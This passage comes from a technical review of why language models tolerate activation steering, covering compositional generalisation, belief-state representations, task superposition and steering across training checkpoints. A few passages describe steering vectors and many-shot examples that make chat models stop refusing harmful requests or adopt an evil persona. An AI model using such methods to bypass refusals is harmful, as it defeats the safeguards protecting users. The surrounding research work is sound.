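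*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) reports that models trained on a toy two-step task with 50 tokens failed to generalise until they had about 20,000 training examples, then succeeded completely. This threshold depended mainly on properties of the data, not on the model's capacity or architecture. The argument from diversity is therefore stronger if it rests on a preference for simple solutions rather than on limited model capacity.

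Redhardt and colleagues also varied which combinations of modules the training set contained. Models generalised worse when some modules appeared only with each other, even though every module appeared somewhere in the set. A text corpus would have the same gap if it mentioned weddings only in French and dogs only in English, because it would contain no examples of how a wedding should affect an English sentence.

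When the networks did generalise, a linear probe could recover a task's modules from the activations. But each of these tasks is a small network whose weights are a weighted sum of its modules. This additive structure may favour a linear code, and text doesn't have it built in.

### More combinations or more data

Uselis and colleagues separated the variety of the training data from its quantity. They trained image classifiers from scratch to name two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with only k of the n values of the other property.

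When each property had three values and each value appeared with two partners, the classifiers were almost perfect on combinations they had seen, but their accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% on unseen ones. With one partner per value, accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% after training on four times as many images. Adding combinations helped much more than adding images. The table shows how the classifiers changed. Additivity is the share of the variation in activations explained by a sum of one vector per property.

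| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a probe | Additivity | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | below 80% | little | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | about 100% | starting to rise | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | about 100% | above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, a probe can read both properties perfectly even though the activations are not yet close to additive. The earlier example with one neuron for each colour-shape pair had the same problem, and steering produced a jumble there.

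These accuracies are optimistic because the researchers used the test images to choose the best version of each model. A threshold of 75% of full combinations would be discouraging for language, but covering the pairs may be enough. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), robots trained on 16 of 64 tasks, chosen to include every pair of instruction factors, succeeded 78.2% of the time on the tasks left out. Robots trained on all 64 succeeded 78.6% of the time overall.

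The choice of combinations matters in language models too. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes models with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights that were trained further on short programs. After training on 100 two-step examples that no simpler shortcut could reproduce, the models solved 17.0%, 18.3% and 25.4% of new two-step problems within 64 attempts. With randomly chosen two-step examples, or one-step examples only, they solved at most 2.2%. Similarly, if every legal text in a corpus were formal and every other text informal, one feature could represent both properties. The model would have to separate them only if the corpus also included informal legal texts or formal texts on other subjects.

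### Why generalisation might require addition

A theorem about vision models links generalisation to additive activations more directly. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider a trained network with fixed activations and train a linear classifier for each concept on some combinations of concept values. They require the classifiers to be right on every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. For yes-or-no concepts, each activation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and the change in activation from switching one concept must be perpendicular to the change from switching any other.

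The proof uses gradient descent's tendency to find the boundary with the widest margin. If that boundary must stay the same for every permitted training set, all the examples on one side must be equally far from it. Changing an object's shape therefore can't move the activation towards or away from the colour boundary, so the resulting change in activation is perpendicular to the direction the colour classifier uses.

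The requirement of identical probabilities is strict. A language model trains once, on one corpus, and its later layers are not linear classifiers retrained on different subsets. The activations of existing vision models are also only partly additive. Sums of concept vectors explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variation in these activations, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with more additive activations generalised better, but this correlation doesn't show which property causes the other.

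### Additive vectors from word statistics

For word vectors, the statistics of text may supply the additive structure. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine, and assume that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently. If P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, then

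log [P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))] = L₁(i, j) + L₂(i, j) + … + L_d(i, j),

where each term depends only on whether i and j have one particular attribute. "King" and "queen" differ in a single attribute, so when we subtract their values for any third word, every term except the one for femininity cancels. "Man" and "woman" leave the same remainder. Word vectors that reproduce these logarithms therefore have the same difference for both pairs.

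The result holds even when much of the data is missing. A simulation with 12 attributes has 4,096 possible words, one for each combination. Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of them, which removed more than 97% of the table of word pairs, and also added noise. The analogies still worked very well. In tests on Wikipedia, deleting the counts of how often pairs such as "king" and "queen" occur together also did little harm.

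The image classifiers needed far more of the combinations, probably because they had to learn from pixels that the two properties vary separately. In the word model, the attributes are assumed to act independently. Words with several meanings, such as "bank", are an acknowledged complication.

The exact training method seems to matter less. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) shows that pulling together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushing other vectors apart is enough to make analogies form parallel lines. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) had already derived analogies from co-occurrence and explained why they hold despite some noise. But all three theories give each word one fixed vector, while a language model computes a new activation for each context.

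### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, lets us separate the effect of varied subjects from the effect of varied combinations. Its training data covers only one subject, but each of the 64 squares can be black, white or empty, which gives roughly 10³⁰ arrangements, though legal play can't reach all of them. If varied combinations are what matters, the model should have a reusable feature for the state of each square.

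In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) edited an Othello model's activations by adding a probe's direction for one square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board in 1,000 test cases. Flipping a disc led to 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. For removing a disc, the figures were 0.02 and 2.73. An earlier team had found that edits work even when no legal game could lead to the resulting board, which is good evidence that features can work in combinations absent from training.

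Repeating the edit at several layers helps because later layers may undo it. In one case in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the layer after the edit restored the original disc, and the change lasted only when the researchers repeated the edit in later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) attributes the weaker effect of single-layer edits to the earlier positions, which still hold information about the real board.

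Larger edits have been tested less thoroughly. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, flipped two discs at layer 4 of a similar model and got almost perfect predictions. In another case, flipping the disc on corner square A1 also flipped its neighbour B2. Baldwin considered it infeasible to flip ten or more discs this way, but did not measure how the errors grow with the number of edits.

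Baldwin also changed the whole board at once by using the probe in reverse to compute an activation from a desired board, then overwriting the model's own activation with it. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5. The model's moves closely but not perfectly matched the new board. Because this method replaces the original activation, it does not test whether the model could handle two boards added together.

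Another of Baldwin's experiments fits the diversity argument especially well. He trained a second model on games in which the players preferred moves near one corner. A probe identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy, but adding the probe's direction to the activations never fully reversed the preference. Stronger additions made the model give similar probabilities to legal and illegal moves. The preferred corner is closely related to where the discs lie, and the edit also disturbed the model's representation of the board. Features that varied together in training were therefore hard to change separately, although the probe's direction may itself have mixed them.

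Othello-GPT is weaker evidence for the role of limited capacity. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda says the model is probably larger than its task requires. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a single-layer version also represents the board linearly, so the linear code appears in both small and large models. Nanda also points out that the original model was trained with dropout, which makes it harder to attribute its tolerance of combined activations solely to the variety of positions it was trained on.

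### From new combinations to sums of states

Even if every step of the argument holds, it doesn't show that a model can handle the sum of two whole activations. In the example with 20 attributes, the activation of any real text is a sum of 20 vectors, one for each attribute. Adding the activation of a second text gives 40 vectors, two for each attribute. The sum may indicate both French and English, both the third position and the twelfth, and both a noun and a verb as the next word. None of the 10²⁰ combinations has two values for the same attribute, so a model could handle all of them perfectly and still fail on the sum. Similarly, adding the activations of two Othello games would mark some squares as holding both players' discs.

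Two topics can appear in the same text, however, so a vector that adds little besides weddings to a prompt about dogs produces a combination close to an ordinary one. Diverse training text therefore explains the blending of topics better than it explains the mixing of whole states. This explanation also fits the earlier failure at the last position of a prompt, where the two texts required different next words.

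If this is right, differences should work better than whole states, because subtraction removes most of the second set of values. The measurements on GPT-J are consistent with this, but the small blind trial on GPT-2-XL showed no advantage. FLAN-T5's fluent answers from sums of two whole questions are also hard to explain by diversity alone.

Diverse training text does little to explain why GPT-2-XL tolerates random vectors, which are not combinations of learned features, so at least part of the model's fluency must have another cause. Diverse text also does not prepare a model for a feature at several times its normal strength.

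### What would refute the explanation

Researchers could test the explanation by training two language models of the same size on artificial corpora of the same length. Each topic, tone and language would appear as often in one corpus as in the other, but one corpus would include nearly every pairing of them, while the other would combine each with only a few others. The researchers would then add the same kinds of steering vector to both models, scaled to the same fraction of the activation's norm.

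If diversity matters, the model trained on the varied corpus should blend the added content more reliably, especially in pairs that neither corpus contained. If both models blended it equally well, that would refute the explanation. If the varied corpus made activations more additive but did not improve steering, variety would explain how the model represents text, but not why it tolerates combined activations.

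## Whether single inputs already produce mixed states

Ordinary text may sometimes produce activations similar to composed ones, although the explanations so far assume it never does. A text that begins "The flowers arrived at the church" could be about a wedding or a funeral, and a model that predicts it well must give some probability to both continuations. If its activation for this text lies between a wedding activation and a funeral activation, training has already fitted the later layers to one kind of mixture.

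Attention also mixes activations, because each head outputs a weighted average of values from different positions. These averages are only a partial precedent for steering, because the values all come from one text and the head adds its average to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) finds that, in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, attention heads carry out part of the calculation an ideal observer would use to revise its beliefs about what is generating the sequence.

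### Averaging two beliefs

Suppose that a process with several hidden states generates a text. A belief b is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. When a new token x arrives, an ideal observer replaces b with

b′ = b·T_x / (sum of the entries of b·T_x),

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T_x is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The best possible prediction of the next token depends on the earlier text only through b.

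The strongest version of the argument assumes that the activation depends on the belief in the simplest possible way,

r(b) = A·b + u,

where the matrix A and the vector u are the same for every text. The average of two activations is then

[r(b₁) + r(b₂)] / 2 = A·[(b₁ + b₂) / 2] + u,

which is exactly the activation for the averaged belief.

In a two-state example, a text is about either a wedding or a funeral, and the two are equally probable before the first word. The activation is the probability of a wedding times (4, 0), plus the probability of a funeral times (0, 2), plus (1, 1). "Champagne" is nine times as likely in a wedding text, "coffin" is nine times as likely in a funeral text, and "flowers" is equally likely in both.

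| First word | Belief (wedding, funeral) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Champagne" | (0.9, 0.1) | (4.6, 1.2) |
| "Coffin" | (0.1, 0.9) | (1.4, 2.8) |
| "Flowers" | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 2) |
| Average of "Champagne" and "Coffin" | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 2) |

The later layers process the average just as they process the activation for "Flowers", so they need no special tolerance for it. This is true in this example because some text produces the averaged belief. If the language had no neutral words, the average might not match the belief produced by any text, and the later layers would have to interpolate.

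The averaged state represents "a wedding or a funeral", not "a wedding and a funeral". A model in this state would begin an ordinary text about one or the other, and the first word specific to either topic would determine which. The argument therefore supports expecting fluent text, but not text that combines topics, such as a story about dogs at a wedding.

### Evidence that activations encode beliefs

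In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from processes with three to five hidden states. One process has three states, so each belief, a probability distribution over those states, is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs from its sequences form a fractal. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle recovered the fractal. The fit improved during training, and the pattern collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence.

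However, they fitted a map from activations to beliefs, and the averaging argument needs a map from beliefs to activations. Suppose a model encodes a probability p as (p, p²). The first entry is p itself, so a linear readout is perfect. The average of the activations for p = 0 and p = 1 is (0.5, 0.5), but the activation for p = 0.5 is (0.5, 0.25). The readout gives the correct average belief, 0.5, even though no belief produces the activation (0.5, 0.5). A successful readout therefore establishes only part of what the argument assumes.

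Another of their processes has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which predict the same next token. The researchers could recover these beliefs only from the activations of all layers together, so a single layer's activation may not contain the whole belief, and averaging at one layer would then average only part of it. They also note that someone had hand-built a transformer that solves this task perfectly without a linear code, so good prediction does not require one.

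A readout can also succeed for reasons unrelated to training. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on a process with four hidden states and found that a linear probe recovered the beliefs about equally well from an untrained transformer. The last four tokens alone were at least as informative as the trained activations. Interventions gave better evidence. When the state was easy to infer from the tokens, replacing an activation with the average of many activations from one state brought the predictions much closer to the correct ones for that state, reducing the KL divergence from 0.785 to 0.323. Using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. An average of activations can therefore carry usable information about a state, though the remaining divergence is considerable.

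Evidence from realistic text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions, switching direction about every 20 tokens. A model with 110 million weights then learned to predict this text. A linear readout of its activations accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal belief about which direction was active. The readout picked the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with access to Gemma's probabilities. The model evidently tracked the hidden variable, but a readout that accounts for only half of the variation does not establish an exact code.

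*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) comes closest to testing averages in a language model. It describes a model trained to make recommendations by updating its beliefs about a user's preferences. Over eight consecutive layers, the researchers averaged the model's activations in equal parts with a typical activation for a particular preference, and the recommendations followed the inserted belief. In the upper layers, they could still read the belief from the activations but could no longer use it to steer the recommendations.

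### From "either" to "both"

A text has many hidden variables, such as topic and tone. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026) trained transformers on sequences that combined five independent hidden processes into single tokens. Representing a joint belief about all five processes takes 242 dimensions, while representing five separate beliefs takes only 10. The activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, with a perpendicular set for each process, even in models with enough dimensions to represent the joint belief.

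If a model stores its beliefs about different attributes separately, averaging two activations can lose the link between those attributes. Suppose that one text is certainly about a wedding and cheerful, and another is certainly about a funeral and sad. The average of the two joint beliefs gives a probability of one half to a cheerful wedding and one half to a sad funeral. If the model stores topic and tone separately, the averaged activation contains only an even split between the topics and an even split between the tones, so a cheerful funeral is as likely as a sad one.

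This lets the model blend two texts, taking its topic from one and its tone from the other. But it prevents parallel processing, which requires the model to track which tone belongs to which topic. The same kind of information was lost in the earlier example where Alice's and Bob's cities became interchangeable.

### A midpoint between two number distributions

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, question whether straight lines between activations are meaningful. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right mean and spread. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curved path. They then moved an activation halfway along the straight line from the average activation for 300 to the average for 700. They wanted predictions with a mean of 500 and the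 original standard deviation of 100, but the predictions were much more spread out. Following the curve kept the spread closer to 100.

The result shows that linear steering can miss its target, but it does not refute the averaging argument. An averaged belief would be an even split between means of 300 and 700, not certainty that the mean is 500, so it predicts two peaks and a standard deviation of about 224. A curved path is also compatible with r(b) = A·b + u, because each possible mean is a separate hidden state and can have its own direction. Ordinary input can produce something similar. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions became broad and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Checking for two peaks at the midpoint would be more informative than measuring the spread of the predictions.

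### Differences and large coefficients

Most steering does not average activations. If we add c times the difference between two activations to a third, the result is

r(b₁) + c · [r(b₂) − r(b₃)] = A·[b₁ + c · (b₂ − b₃)] + u.

The expression in brackets still sums to one, but it need not be a belief. In the wedding example, we can start from "Flowers" and add the difference between "Champagne" and "Coffin". A coefficient of 0.5 gives (0.9, 0.1), the activation for "Champagne". A coefficient of 1 gives (1.3, −0.3), and a coefficient of 10 gives (8.5, −7.5). No text gives a funeral a negative probability, so the averaging argument does not apply to the last two activations.

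Whole states are an exception because layer normalisation makes adding them equivalent to averaging them, so the next layer reads a weighted average of the two beliefs. The argument therefore applies to the first reading of the FLAN-T5 mixtures, but not to the differences that Turner and colleagues usually added to GPT-2-XL.

A different account of beliefs does cover differences. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering adds to the logarithm of the odds of a concept. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic one. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 answers in character, and they also steered it towards or away from the persona. They fitted the formula

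log-odds of the persona = a·c + p + γ·N^(1−α),

where c is the coefficient, N is the number of examples, p is the starting log-odds, and a, γ and α are constants. Its predictions for coefficients left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour. A larger coefficient meant that the model needed fewer examples before it adopted the persona, so steering had much the same effect as more evidence in the prompt.

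This account and the first cannot both hold in general. If two activations represent probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, their average represents 0.745 if activations are linear in probabilities, but about 0.91 if they are linear in log-odds. The log-odds account also allows any coefficient, since every number is a possible log-odds. For example, adding the "Champagne" minus "Coffin" difference to "Flowers" with a coefficient of 1 gives odds of 81 to 1 in favour of a wedding.

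But a belief may be possible even though no text would justify it. With a coefficient of 10, for example, the probability of a funeral would be about 1 in 10¹⁹. Bigelow and colleagues found that the formula held only for moderate coefficients, from −3 to 3 for some personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for others. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini. Within those limits, the results support blending, because the model answered the prompt's question in the character that the vector supplied, but the test required only a yes or a no.

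### Several tasks in one prompt

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studied task superposition by mixing examples of several tasks in ordinary prompts. In one experiment, the prompt contained additions with answers in numerals, English, French and Spanish, in random order, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of about 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. The researchers tested this model, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B on four sets of tasks, with 20 examples of each task. In every set, each model typically gave appreciable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. But the models strongly favored some tasks over others, and they gave almost no probability to the right answer when the task was to name a word's last letter.

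Web text might contain mixtures of tasks, so Xiong and colleagues trained a model with about 86 million weights only on prompts that each contained examples of a single task. Each task was to copy the character at a fixed position in a string of eight different characters. The researchers then gave the model prompts in which half of the examples copied the second character and half copied the sixth. The model gave each of the two answers a probability of about 0.5, and when the researchers varied the proportions of examples, the probabilities changed to match. A second model, trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9, behaved similarly.

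Averaging across examples is a more natural explanation of this result than learned uncertainty. The eight characters are all different, so a single example reveals the task. An ideal observer who knew that prompts never mix tasks would therefore consider a mixed prompt impossible, and the update formula above would divide by zero. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can identify the task of each example, average the results, and weight each task's answer by that task's share of the examples. They do not show that training produces this solution, but attention is well suited to the averaging step. If the small model does something similar, its architecture and its training on unmixed prompts were enough to produce sensible behaviour on a mixture.

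Because mixed prompts involve no added activations, Xiong and colleagues also tested composed ones in Llama-3 8B. They recorded a task vector V₁ from examples of one task and V₂ from examples of another, and inserted

λ · V₁ + (1 − λ) · V₂

into the processing of a new question. The model gave probability to both answers, but more of the probability went to irrelevant outputs than with a mixed prompt, and the split followed λ less closely. When they combined translation into German with translation into Italian, irrelevant outputs had a large share in total, although the two right answers were still usually the most probable. Task vectors from mixed prompts also lay between those from pure prompts, in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks.

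This is the best evidence that a composed activation can support a limited form of parallel processing. The model has to work out two answers in one forward pass, and both appear in its predictions. But it applies two short tasks to one question instead of processing two unrelated texts. After the first token, it also tends to continue with a single task, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse".

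### Averaged words

*Superposed Decoding*, described earlier, averages the vectors for words before any layer has processed them. The drafts' fluency cannot come from the method's table of common word sequences, since text from the table alone had an average perplexity of 152.75, compared with about 10 or less for the drafts. This is good evidence that Llama-2-7B remains fluent when its inputs are averages of the vectors for similar words.

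*Soft Thinking* (2025) applies averaging to reasoning. At each step, instead of choosing one token, the method averages the vectors of the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the result back to the model. *Soft Thinking* suggests that this keeps several lines of reasoning open in parallel.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They tested three models with 32 billion weights on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming.

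| Average score | Averaged tokens | Most probable token | Randomly sampled token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.13 | 71.57 | 78.50 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.06 | 82.64 | 82.35 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 79.21 | 76.85 | 82.99 |

Averaging did worse than ordinary sampling in all three models. To find out why, the researchers examined nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B. Its predictions after an averaged token were almost identical to those after the most probable token alone, and usually very different from those after the second most probable one.

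Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. When they replaced an averaged token with the most probable one, the new activations had a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the averages were hardly mixtures. The weights had an average entropy of 0.18 and 0.10 nats respectively, equivalent to splitting the weight between two tokens roughly 95.5% to 4.5% and 98% to 2%. Any model would treat such an average much like the most probable token.

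Another experiment by Wu and colleagues avoids this problem. At points where the two leading tokens had different meanings, they set the tokens' weights to 0.6 and 0.4 and estimated what the model would predict at each layer. Traces of both tokens grew over the first two or three layers, then the first token's path took over and the second's faded. The model stays fluent but discards one of the inputs, which fits the activation plateaus described earlier, where the output jumps from one text to the other.

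Mixtures of tasks may last longer than mixtures of words because, in training, a model often has to predict text whose topic or purpose is uncertain, while the token it has just read is never uncertain. Averaging words makes the token itself uncertain, and settling on the likelier word is a reasonable response. The depth at which the experiments insert their mixtures may also matter. An averaged word passes through every layer, while a task vector enters partway through the network, which leaves fewer layers in which the model can settle on one task.

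Training on mixtures can change this behaviour. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to reason by feeding their own activations back as inputs. These activations represented several possible next steps at once, and removing the feedback steps cut a four-layer model's accuracy from 96.2% to 16.0%. A GPT-2 model that had learned from ordinary text before the same kind of training scored 99.0% with or without the feedback steps, because it had learned to find the answer directly from the question. Ordinary next-token training therefore does not seem to produce this kind of parallel processing, even when later training gives the model a chance to use it.

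### Whether a prompt can reach a steered state

If ordinary text already produces mixed states, some prompt should produce a state close to a steered one. Mishra and colleagues proved that an exact match is almost surely impossible, and that a match deliberately forced at one position almost surely fails at the next. Their experiments give some idea of how large the mismatch is. They steered three small chat models, with 0.5 to 1 billion weights, to stop refusing harmful requests or to adopt an evil persona. They then searched for a matching prompt of the same length by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position.

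The method easily recovered prompts from unsteered activations, but it failed at the first token for every steered prompt. When the researchers chose the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, even after strong steering. Without steering, the model refuses that prompt, so the nearest ordinary state they found leads to different behaviour. This is evidence against the idea that a steered activation works because it is almost the same as the activation some suitable text would produce.

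Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the question. With 32 or more, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often complied, as it did under steering. But the distance between its activations and the steered ones grew with the number of examples, and was smallest with none.

This may be compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' finding that examples and steering have interchangeable effects, because the two results measure different things. A long list of examples changes the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the distance includes all of them. The answer may depend on only a few directions, and the examples and the vector could have moved the activation by similar amounts along those. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that the effect of any added instruction can also be written as a vector added to the activations, though this vector varies from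 token to token in a complicated way. Ordinary prompts could then prepare the later layers for the steered component without ever producing the whole steered activation.

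## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Most of the explanations fit the main examples of steering, so more examples of that kind won't help us choose between them. Their predictions differ for other cases, such as untrained networks, random vectors and models without normalisation. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the whole cause of tolerance. "Silent" means the explanation makes no prediction.

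| Explanation | Present before training? | Needs normalisation? | Needs dropout? | Averages do better than sums of equal length? | Meaningful and random vectors differ? | Output blends instead of switching? | Grows with data variety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum in the residual stream | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Linear representations | No | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes | Yes | Silent |
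| Layer normalisation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Silent | No |
| Noise in training (dropout) | No | Silent | Yes | Silent | Yes | No | Silent |
| Learned error correction | No | Silent | No | Silent | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Diverse training text | No | Silent | Silent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed states from ordinary text | No | Silent | Silent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Silent |
| Answer so far | Answered: not for meaningful content | Open | Answered: no | Open | Answered: yes | Answered: both happen | Open for language models |

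Comparing h + a with the average (h + a)/2 is uninformative once both are scaled to the same length, because they become the same vector. A more useful test compares an average with h + (a − b), which adds a difference to h. If ordinary text already produces mixed states, the average should do better, because the average of two beliefs is always a possible belief. Under the diversity explanation, h + (a − b) should do better, because an average can contain two languages or two next words at once, and subtracting b removes much of this conflict.

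Error correction alone does not predict whether a model will blend combined activations, because blending is possible if each feature has its own threshold but not if each text has a single plateau around it. Repair learned from dropout would remove the added content altogether.

Dropout in training is not necessary for a model to tolerate steering, because researchers can steer GPT-J and Llama, which were both trained without it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a task's function vector with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the function vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and four other vectors had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the function vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random vector had an effect of 0.175, but three structured vectors meant for comparison had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. A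 random vector is therefore not a sufficient control, because another vector can have a larger effect without being specific to the intended task.

### Steering at different stages of training

Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. A model's checkpoints all have the same architecture, so any difference in how they respond to steering must come from training.

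In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered checkpoints taken every 15,000 steps from CrystalCoder, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogues because the base models answered prompts with unrelated text. To find a vector for anger, they ran the model on pairs of short scenarios, one about anger and one about another emotion. They recorded the activations at the last token and used the direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most. They added 40 times this vector to the activations in the top 10 of the model's 32 layers.

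ChatGPT rated the anger in each reply. Its example of a 10 was a steered reply from CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned version of the final model. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and their effects remained weak. The model could express anger when a prompt asked for it well before steering with a vector could produce it.

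She and colleagues also steered the model towards correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints. It began to raise accuracy on OBQA 65% of the way through training, on RACE at 90%, and on the easy and hard parts of ARC at 98% and 99%. For a second open model, Amber, they measured how well activations aligned with the emotion vectors and found a similar pattern over training.

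Anger became steerable late in CrystalCoder's training, which is evidence against a purely architectural explanation. The model had the same residual stream and normalisation at 50% of training as at 70%. It had also learned a good deal of language by then. At 7% of training, the base model already answered 37.8% of the hard ARC questions correctly, compared with 47.3% at the end and about 25% for guessing. If the architecture were enough, anger should have been steerable by the 50% point. The residual stream may still be necessary for steering.

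But steering can work much earlier than this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of training. The researchers had the model continue texts about a character called Alex, who was either evil or kind, and took the difference between the average activations of the two sets to get a steering vector. They did the same for flattery, rudeness and humour. Steering worked from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, it worked at the earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4%.

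For example, 0.34% of the way through pretraining, OLMo was given a sentence to continue about how Alex might deal with business competitors. With the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with random vectors and with vectors computed after shuffling the texts' labels, the effects were near zero. The real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large.

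The size of the added vector may explain much of the disagreement about timing. Moskvoretskii et al. scaled the vector to 30% or 50% of the average activation length at each OLMo checkpoint, because that length varies greatly during training. She et al. used a fixed coefficient, which could overwhelm the activations at one checkpoint and barely change them at another. They also report that a coefficient of about 10, not 40, gave the strongest effects in the Crystal models.

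The choice of layers may matter too. OLMo received the vector at a single layer, 16 or 20, while CrystalCoder received it at the top ten layers. Lee and colleagues found that steering a 28-layer model worked best at layer 15. The OLMo and CrystalCoder studies also used different models and concepts, so only a test of both methods on the same checkpoints could show which difference matters. Until then, the 68% figure shows only when one method began to work, which may not be when tolerance began.

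The earlier date weakens the argument from timing. A model can hardly write after 0.1% of pretraining, so failing to steer it then is weak evidence about its architecture. The differences between concepts are better evidence. In OLMo, the evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector was still weak at the end of pretraining. Both passed through the same stream in the same network, so the architecture cannot explain the difference.

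How often a concept occurs in the training text might explain why models tolerate combined activations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between France and Paris. Linear representations of a relation consistently formed once its pairs of words had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B, regardless of when in training this happened. Whether personas have similar thresholds is unknown.

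OLMo's earliest usable persona vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the final model, including versions later trained as chat assistants. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine much closer to zero, so training seems to fix part of the direction early and refine the rest.

### A fair measure for an untrained network

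An untrained network gives almost the same probability to every token, so with GPT-2's vocabulary its perplexity is about 50,000. Adding a vector hardly changes that, so the perplexity ratio is close to 1, which would suggest perfect tolerance. A person reading the output would see gibberish and conclude that the network tolerates nothing. Both judgements would be the same if no vector had been added.

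A fair measure compares the network with itself. For their mixtures of two activations A and B, Janiak and colleagues computed

relative distance = |F(mixture) − F(A)| / |F(B) − F(A)|,

where F gives the activation after the last layer. The value is 0 when the input is A and 1 when it is B, whether or not the output makes sense. The nearly straight line that they found in untrained networks means that proportional mixing is present before training, so the architecture can explain it. But the outputs being mixed are meaningless.

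To measure meaning separately, researchers could add a wedding vector and record how much the log-probability of related words such as "bride" rises, then subtract the average rise for random vectors of the same length. This content score should be about zero in an untrained network and grow only as the network learns what weddings involve.

The test must not count the word "wedding" itself, because some models, including OLMo-1B, use the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them. In these models, adding a vector that contains the looked-up vector for " wedding" would raise that token's score even if the weights were random.

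### An experiment with eight kinds of model

One experiment could address all seven questions using 24 small language models, each with 12 layers and about 100 million weights. The models would differ in whether they use normalisation, whether their dropout rate is 0 or 0.1, and whether their training text is varied or narrow. There would be three runs of each of the eight combinations, from different random starting weights.

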